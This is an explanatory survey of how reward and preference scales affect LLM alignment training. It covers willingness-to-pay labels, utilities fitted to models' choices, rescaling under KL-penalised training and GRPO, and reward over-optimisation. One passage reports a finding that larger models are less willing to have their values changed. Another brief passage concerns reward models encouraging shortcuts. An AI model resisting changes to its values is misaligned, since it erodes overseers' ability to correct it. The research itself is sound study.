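Weighing a gain in one place against a loss in another requires knowing how large each is, not just how the outcomes are ranked. An evaluator does this when comparing two models' mean rewards, and so does a developer whose model can't give the best possible response to every prompt. Training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy also depends on the size of the reward, because the reward is weighed against the penalty.

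### Why picks cannot settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only which response won each comparison can always find the model a developer would most prefer among those it could build.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better birthday poem. Two developers make the same pick on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem, so they prefer different models overall. Any method that uses only their picks must recommend the same model to both, so one of them gets the model they like less.

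The theorem does not matter if some available model gives the best response to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum checked whether real training involves trade-offs by tracking the error on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the comparisons was larger at the end than at the start.

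The theorem covers only data that record winners, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice rates don't show how much better one response is either. Nearly everyone will pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and nearly everyone will pick sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both rates are close to 100%, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same importance. The argument is convincing because a choice rate shows how reliably people notice that one response is better, and people can notice a trivial difference very reliably.

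Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on response pairs from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The labellers reported that adding an amount took 6–10% longer than only picking the better response. Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO to fit the stated amounts as well as the preferred responses.

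On held-out pairs, the gaps learned from amounts had a 55.92% lower squared error against labellers' stated amounts than the gaps learned from picks. The labels evidently carry a learnable signal about size. But only the method that learned from amounts was trained to reduce that error, so the figure is little evidence about whether the amounts are the right measure of importance.

Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This is weak evidence because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic curve only for repeated judgments of one pair, and lets the gaps have any distribution across different pairs.

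The comparison of the trained models gave these results:

| Test | DPO on picks | DPO on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that the labeller preferred overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favoured the preferred response on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
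| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The top row is the most direct test of the theorem. Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. The two methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, and the one that used amounts was right in 92% of those, against 33% for picks. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions and expanded this one after promising results, which may exaggerate the difference. Picks alone were still right in 83% of all cases, so ordinal data often suffices even where the theorem shows it can fail.

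The remaining rows fit the idea that amounts direct training towards important differences and away from style, but they lack significance tests and vary a lot with the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. On held-out pairs, a weaker penalty widened the advantage of training on amounts from half a point to fifteen points (65% against 50%), and a stronger one removed it (34% each). On tests with objective answers, such as the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. In a separate simulation labelled by a known reward function, training on the function's exact reward gaps gave 50% more mean reward than training on its choices.

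### Does money measure utility linearly?

Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, so that the amount someone would pay for an improvement measures the difference in utility it makes to them. An improvement they would pay 5 dollars for is then worth exactly five times as much to them as one they would pay 1 dollar for, however much they have already spent.

Dollars and utility can rank two models differently when a person's utility is not linear in money. Suppose a person has 100 dollars and values money by its logarithm, so paying w dollars lowers their utility by log(100/(100 − w)). One model removes a single error that this person would pay up to 50 dollars to avoid. A rival removes six errors that they would pay up to 9 dollars each to avoid. The rival ranks higher in dollars, 54 to 50, but the first model ranks higher in utility, 0.69 to 0.57. If the person has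 10,000 dollars and would pay the same amounts, the rival ranks higher in both.

Linearity is a reasonable approximation when the amounts of money are small compared with what people have, which is probably true for most chatbot answers. It is least accurate for the errors that matter most to safety, because people would give up a large share of their money to avoid a catastrophe, and nobody can pay more than they own.

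The labellers stated amounts but did not pay them, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. Some labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars, and the dataset pools both kinds of answer. Only one person labelled each training example, and in a separate check the labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts preserves that person's own trade-offs, but treating the results as comparable across people requires a further assumption.

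### Utilities fitted to language models' own choices

Researchers have applied the same methods to the choices of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. A model that always answered "A" therefore chose each outcome 50% of the time, which they counted as indifference.

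They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until they reproduce the observed choice rates as closely as possible. It then selects more pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar means and few comparisons so far. A single choice rate cannot separate the gap between two means from the noise around it. A rate of 75% fits a gap of 0.67 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a gap of 6.7 with a standard deviation of 10, and only comparisons with other outcomes can distinguish the two. Ten answers also give little information about extreme rates, since a model with a true rate of 74% would answer the same way all ten times in one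 run out of twenty.

The fits were more accurate for larger models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. This supports an ordering of the outcomes, but the estimated sizes of the gaps between them still depend on the assumption of normal noise.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, which could give better evidence that the gaps between utilities are meaningful. For a gamble such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of nothing, they compared the utility fitted to the gamble with the average utility of its outcomes. A nonlinear rescaling would break an exact match, so a match is evidence that the fitted numbers are cardinal. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, so the cardinal interpretation is more credible for them than for weaker ones.

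The unit of value remains arbitrary. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies a choice model in which the probability of an option is proportional to e^(α × value), where α measures how sharply choices respond to value. Doubling every value and halving α changes no choice probability. If a language model picks one option over another 90% of the time, the gap in value may be 2.2 with α = 1 or 1.1 with α = 2. More decisive choices in larger models could therefore reflect stronger preferences or a sharper response to value.

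Helzner removes the ambiguity by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This works within one set of outcomes. If another study adds a far worse outcome, the old ones all end up close together near 1, and the estimate of α has to rise to fit the same choices. Helzner therefore compares values of α only within a single design.

Choices under uncertainty are also ambiguous because they depend on beliefs as well as utilities. An expected utility of 0.4 can come from a 50% chance of something worth 0.8 or an 80% chance of something worth 0.5. In Helzner's simulations, adding gambles with stated probabilities made the utilities identifiable in theory, but narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1% at realistic sample sizes. Mazeika and colleagues face this problem when they use events such as a future election as lotteries, because the prompt gives no probabilities.

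### Which claims about exchange rates need a cardinal scale

The best-known results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they fitted utilities to outcomes of the form "N units of X" and drew a curve through them for each good:

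U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

They then found the quantities at which two goods' curves reach the same utility.

Part of this calculation needs no cardinal scale. If a model is indifferent between ten units of X and one unit of Z, the two amounts have equal utility, and any monotone transformation of all the utilities keeps them equal. Anyone who finds that point of indifference directly can report an exchange rate of ten to one at those quantities without knowing the size of any differences in utility.

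An exchange rate extrapolated beyond the tested quantities can change even when the order of the outcomes does not. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 units of X have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and one unit of Y has utility 3. A logarithmic curve fits the three points for X perfectly and implies that one Y is worth 1,000 units of X, a quantity that nobody tested. Replacing each utility u with u + 0.1u² keeps the order but changes the utilities of X to 0, 1.1 and 2.4, and that of Y to 3.9. A logarithmic curve still fits X well, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, but it now implies that one Y is worth about 1,900 units of X. Mazeika and colleagues drop a good if this error exceeds 0.05, so their check would not catch the change in the exchange rate.

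A single exchange rate can also mislead if the two curves have different slopes. Suppose one Y is worth ten X, but the slope a is 1 for X and 0.8 for Y. Then 100 Y are worth about 400 X, so the rate has fallen from 10 X per Y to about 4.

Claims about the sizes of utility gaps need a cardinal scale. For example, Mazeika and colleagues describe larger models as less willing to have their values changed. They measured the severity of a preference reversal by the utility gap between the two outcomes, then correlated severity with the utility of the change. A monotone transformation of the utilities can alter that correlation. The finding that a model ranks one outcome above another does not depend on the scale.

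### Does any single scale fit?

An exchange rate or a gap makes sense only if a single scale describes the choices. We can test a consequence of any model of the form F(r(a) − r(b)) without knowing F. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, both gaps are zero or more. The gap from a to c is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Therefore a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.

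Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ordering with an increasing link could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, the larger of two cities and the longer-lived of two isotopes. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations of this assumption were larger than any such ordering would produce by chance. They remained significant when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

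The test assumes that noise has the same distribution for every item, so it is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it first appears. A Thurstonian model with separate variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a, b and c have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, then a beats b 84% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, but a beats c only 69% of the time because c is so noisy. Cycles are harder to reconcile with a Thurstonian model, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced a cycle when it sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, the executive more often than an old woman, and the old woman more often than the athlete.

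Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from a mixture of several internally consistent orderings. Suppose a model follows one of three orderings, a–b–c, b–c–a or c–a–b, with equal probability. It then chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. Fitting a single utility scale to these choices gives all three options the same utility, as if the model were indifferent, although each answer follows a definite ranking.

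On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases, with the largest gains on the driving dilemmas and the isotopes. The extra orderings do not always represent values. Some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings placed Denver third among the 50 cities and another placed it 41st, which is an inconsistency about a fact. The mixture also leaves some violations of transitivity unexplained. It found only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks, although that model's choices were also intransitive. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between items could look like several orderings.

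Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a similar check using prices. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If utility is quasi-linear in money, the two kinds of answer must agree. For example, someone who would pay at most 400 dollars for one flight and 450 for another should be indifferent between them when the second costs 50 dollars more.

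All six models failed the joint test. The best-fitting utilities differed from the average answers by 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Depending on the model, the direct estimate of a price difference disagreed with the estimate from two separate valuations in 41.7–87.5% of comparisons, and the two estimates clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1–12.5%. An evaluator can therefore usually use either question to tell which offer is better, but may be misled by relying on the amounts.

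The failure may come from the assumption about money as well as from the models. Quasi-linearity leaves out tight budgets and the effects of wealth, so a model could fail the test because it reasonably took a person's limited budget into account. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their results do not show whether labellers like Whitfill and Slocum's would do better.

### Do fitted utilities predict what models do?

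A scale that fits a model's choices may fail to predict its behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations) and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. In each matched pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third.

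Judges who could not see the promised outcomes preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable effect. A direct appeal for effort raised quality in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve. The promised outcome could also affect quality, since entries written for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

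The prediction would still fail with a better choice of scale, because the test used only the order of the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in forced choices is not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other settings. Other kinds of behaviour may follow the rankings more closely. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

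## When does rescaling a reward change the model trained on it?

Preference training maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy, so the trained model depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

### The optimum of penalised training

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y, r(y) the reward of y, and π(y) the probability that the trained model should give it. The objective is

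Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

and the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, handle that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier α. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + α = 0.

Solving for π(y), and choosing α so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

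where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. It is a maximum because the objective equals β·log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

For two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect on the trained model. This is convenient because pairwise comparisons don't determine that constant. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A nonlinear monotone transformation generally changes the trained model in a way that no adjustment of β can undo, because it changes the ratios of the gaps between rewards.

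Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful, an acceptable and an excellent response with equal probability, and β = 1.

| Method | Rewards | Harmful | Acceptable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised training | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Penalised training | 0, 2, 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Penalised training | 0, 1, 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-2 | any of these | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 |

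A developer with the rewards 0, 2, 4 can recover the first row by setting β = 2. With 0, 1, 4, no value of β works, because matching the first gap requires β = 1 and matching the second requires β = 3.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the rewards. If harmful, acceptable and excellent responses each have probability 1/3, best-of-2 returns a harmful response only when both draws are harmful, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Both draws are acceptable or worse with probability 4/9, so best-of-2 returns an acceptable response with probability 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 and an excellent one with probability 5/9. In general, if a single draw is no better than some level with probability F, the best of n draws is no better than that level with probability Fⁿ.

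### Setting the scale by defining a good response

Monotone transformations of the reward change the result of training, so a developer has to choose one, even if the choice is to use the raw reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a transformation from the goal that the trained model should behave as the reference policy would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y should then be proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y). Matching this to the optimum at β = 1 gives log P(good | y) as the reward.

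They count a response as good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the transformed reward is

u(y) = log P(y beats the reference response) = −log(1 + e^−(r(y) − r_ref)).

For responses well below the reference response, u rises almost one for one with r, but it is nearly flat for responses well above it. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but with β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by 1.01.

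Subtracting r_ref removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, which is harmless in ordinary penalised training but would change the result of a nonlinear transformation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid step made no difference, as expected from the formula for the optimum. Using the log-sigmoid step alone made results worse.

For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of rewards among responses from the model before training. Models trained on transformed rewards did better than models trained on raw rewards at every level of divergence, according to evaluators not used in training. The models trained on transformed rewards also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

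The same transformation can also be used to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Their summed Bradley–Terry rewards are equal, so training on the raw sum favours neither. If judgments of the two properties are independent for a given response, the chance of being good on both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second. The sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of this chance, so training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 1.8.

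This method replaces an arbitrary reward scale with a meaningful one, the rate at which people prefer a response to a stated alternative. Training is still not invariant to rescaling, because doubling r before the transformation changes u nonlinearly. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice rates also still applies, since a clumsy answer and a catastrophic one receive the same u if both lose to the reference response 99.9% of the time.

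### Replacing a reward with its quantile

Balashankar and colleagues remove the original scale altogether. They replace the reward of y with its quantile under the reference policy, which they call the calibrated reward:

C(y) = P(r(y) > r(z)) + ½·P(r(y) = r(z)),

where z is a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt. For any strictly increasing function m, m(r(y)) > m(r(z)) exactly when r(y) > r(z), and the same holds for ties. Both probabilities stay the same, so C does too.

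In the three-response example, C is 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 whether the rewards are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 4. Training on C with β = 1/3 gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 in both cases.

Using the quantile also makes β comparable across reward models. If ties are negligible, C is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the reward model, so the optimum for a given β always has the same divergence from the reference policy and the same win rate against it. For β = 0.1, the win rate is 90% and the divergence is 1.30. Best-of-9 sampling has the same win rate at a divergence of 1.31. Best-of-n sampling gives y the probability n·π₀(y)·C(y)^(n−1), which is also the optimum of penalised training on log C with β = 1/(n−1).

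The average of C over the trained model's responses is its win rate against the reference policy. Training on C therefore weighs gains against losses by how common the responses are, as a win rate does. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are harmful, 49% are acceptable and 50% are excellent. Their quantiles are 0.005, 0.255 and 0.75, and training with β = 1 cuts the harmful share only to 0.6%. With raw rewards of −10, 0 and 1, the same training would cut it to below one in a million.

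A developer can apply a further function to C to suit how people will use the model. To prepare a model for an attacker who draws several responses and keeps the worst one, Balashankar and colleagues train on −e^(−10C), which rises steeply at low quantiles and is almost flat at high ones. For a model whose users will keep the best of four responses, they use e^(10C) instead. Compared with the best existing method they tested, these choices raised win rates by up to 5% in the first setting and up to 3–8% in the second, depending on the task. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

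In practice, the developer has to estimate C by sampling. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 responses per prompt. Their bound implies that, with 95% confidence, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values. That is precise enough to distinguish a typical response from a good one, but not to tell whether a response is in the worst 1%.

### Normalising rewards within a group

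Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards with one another. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, a paper on models that zoom into photographs, give the standard formula for how strongly training encourages response i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, every Aᵢ is zero.

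Replacing each reward r by ar + b, with a positive, changes the group mean μ to aμ + b and the standard deviation σ to aσ, so the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ stays the same. The values of a and b can differ between groups. A nonlinear change can alter the advantages. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 1, 4 give −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so the change makes training discourage the middle response. If a reward takes only two values, such as 0 for wrong and 1 for right, every increasing recoding has the form ar + b, so under group normalisation the recoding doesn't affect training.

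The drawback is that training no longer accounts for how much is at stake in each prompt. Rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 on a medical question and 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 on a birthday poem both become −1, −1, 1, 1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of the penalty. Dividing the reward by σ is like multiplying β by σ, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the model's responses barely differ in reward. σ also changes as the model changes, so training doesn't end at the model given by the exponential formula above.

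Lin and colleagues wanted some groups to count for more than others. Dividing by a separate σ for each group would have cancelled those weights, so they subtract a baseline within each group but divide by a single scale for the whole batch. Training is then insensitive to the unit of reward and to a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, but reward differences keep their relative sizes across prompts.

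Normalising a total reward does not correct for components on mismatched scales. Suppose one response passes a safety check worth 1 point and scores 0 on a style reward, while another fails the check and scores 10 on style. The second has the higher total, 10 to 1, and still does after normalisation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that components with larger numerical ranges dominate in this way. Its remedy is to sample responses before training and use them to put every component on a common, fixed scale. This also sets the components' weights, since equal spreads give them similar influence whether or not they matter equally.

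### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers mostly grade reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Rescaling the rewards without changing their order does not affect this accuracy. Ranking accuracy suits best-of-n sampling, for which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. But it is not enough for training. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank the three responses in the example perfectly, yet with β = 1 the trained model gives each of them about a third of the time, as it did before training.

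Razin and colleagues study how fast training proceeds rather than where it ends. The speed depends on reward variance, the average squared distance of a reward from its mean over the responses of the model being trained. This equals half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two random responses. If the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting point, so training is slow.

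The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. A further theorem shows that, for any simplified starting model with a separate adjustable parameter for every response, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. Progress can be slow under the accurate reward model because it gives nearly equal rewards to all the likely responses, even though it ranks them correctly. The inaccurate one can get most of the order wrong and still make progress fast if it gives one truly good response a much higher reward than everything else.

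To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models normalised to a common scale. An existing high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. They made one further reward model by compressing the true reward's gaps while keeping its order. Four of the rewards show the pattern:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's responses |
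|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the starting model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned only from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models other than the true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting model's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

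The experiment used only six reward models, and the compressed one, built to have low variance, lowers the accuracy correlations. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and sometimes fell. Still, the experiment shows that two rewards with the same perfect ranking can train a model at very different speeds.

Multiplying every reward by a constant c multiplies the variance by c², but in preliminary experiments this did not change the pattern. Razin and colleagues explain that when variance is low, sampling noise can outweigh the signal, and multiplication amplifies both. Variance also depends on the model being trained, because a reward model may separate one model's typical responses well and another's poorly. When they tried four public reward models on several language models, the best reward model varied by language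 model. The reward model with the lowest score on the benchmark RewardBench had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

### Correcting a bias also changes the scale

Reward models often favour longer answers regardless of quality. A common correction estimates how much of the reward comes from length and subtracts it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this correction generally also changes the overall size of the reward, which alters penalised training even if the ranking of responses stays the same.

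Suppose a reward is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, quality with a standard deviation of 0.8 and length with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the total has a standard deviation of 1. Removing the length part reduces the standard deviation to 0.8. Training on the remaining reward with the same β is like scaling it back up to a standard deviation of 1 and training with a β 25% higher, which by itself keeps the model closer to the reference policy. A developer who compares the models before and after the correction therefore sees the effect of removing length combined with the effect of shrinking the reward.

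Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the root-mean-square size of the reward before and after a correction, and they define a scale-normalised version of the correction. Benchmarks that use only rankings cannot detect a change in this size. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model, though differences other than scale could also explain that result.

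The opposite mistake is to use a check that responds to something training ignores. Only comparisons within prompts affect the optimum of penalised training, but the correlation between reward and length over a pool of prompts also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that cut the average absolute value of this pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers instead of longer ones, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the old one.

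Rescaling does not explain every side effect of such corrections. In another experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model expressed more confidence. They attribute this to training that exploits other features once length is no longer rewarded. The size of the penalty is still meaningful only relative to the reward's scale, because doubling the reward model's output would halve the penalty's relative weight.

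### Which parts of an over-optimisation curve depend on the scale?

A learned reward is only a proxy for the true one, so optimizing it too hard can make a model worse. Researchers study this by plotting the mean true reward against the divergence from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that this mean first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence and then falls.

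An order-preserving rescaling of the proxy leaves a best-of-n curve unchanged. In penalised training, multiplying the proxy by a constant changes only which β gives each point on the curve. A nonlinear transformation in penalised training produces different models and can change the curve.

Rescaling the true reward is more serious, because the vertical axis is a mean. Suppose stronger optimisation changes a model's outputs as follows:

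| Optimisation | Harmful | Acceptable | Excellent | Mean with codes 0, 5, 10 | Mean with codes 0, 7, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 70% | 10% | 4.50 | 5.90 |
| Moderate | 15% | 55% | 30% | 5.75 | 6.85 |
| Strong | 30% | 10% | 60% | 6.50 | 6.70 |

The model keeps improving under the first coding but is over-optimised under the second. The initial rise holds under every order-preserving recoding because the moderately optimised model's outputs dominate the original's. The direction of the last change depends on the coding because harmful and excellent outputs both become more common. A fall in the curve therefore holds under every such recoding only if the earlier distribution of true rewards dominates the later one. Positive affine transformations do not move the peak.

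The shape of the curve is less robust still. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the gain in mean true reward is at most

s · √(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to learn the proxy, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence than the logarithm of the amount of data supports does not raise this limit. Changing the unit of the true reward changes s and leaves the rest of the law intact.

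The square root comes from the normal distribution. If the proxy is perfect and true rewards are standard normal, the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 responses has a mean reward of 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, respectively. If we score the same responses by their reward quantiles, the means are 0.909, 0.990 and 0.999. The mean keeps climbing on the original scale but has almost stopped rising on the quantile scale, although the responses are identical.

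Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a large reward model as the true reward and training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They divided the gains by a fixed standard deviation of the true rewards, which removes the unit but not the effect of a nonlinear rescaling. For their smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fitted that proxy's gains slightly better than its square root did. A mild nonlinear change to the true reward could reverse which of these two fits better, but making the gains grow in proportion to M would take a much stronger distortion.

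## How can two reward functions be compared without regard to scale or shaping?

A developer who has learned a reward function from human data needs to know how far it is from the intended one. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch its behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A correct reward looks bad if the training fails, and an incorrect one looks good if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks the outcomes A, C, B. The agent still goes to A when it can, but if A is unavailable, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

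Comparing the reward functions directly avoids the training, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 0, 100, 300 for the same three outcomes rank all behaviour identically, yet their Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 313. Rewards of 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0, −0.001, −0.003 rank behaviour in opposite ways, yet they are only 0.006 apart. A useful distance has to ignore exactly the differences that cannot affect which behaviour scores higher.

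### Changes that leave every policy in the same order

At each step, an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's value by that constant, so the order of the policies stays the same. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, also preserves the order. Here γ is the discount factor and the potential Φ can be any function of states. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for walking from the start of a corridor to the middle and 1 for walking from the middle to the goal, where the task ends. If γ = 0.9, Φ(middle) = 10 and Φ is 0 elsewhere, the shaped rewards for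 the two steps are 9 and −9. Walking to the goal has a discounted return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Walking to the middle and waiting there forever has a return of 0 under both, because each step of waiting has a shaped reward of −1, and the discounted sum of these is −9, which cancels the 9 for reaching the middle.

In general, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

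A third harmless change is redistributing reward among the possible next states. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in both. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions order all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states.

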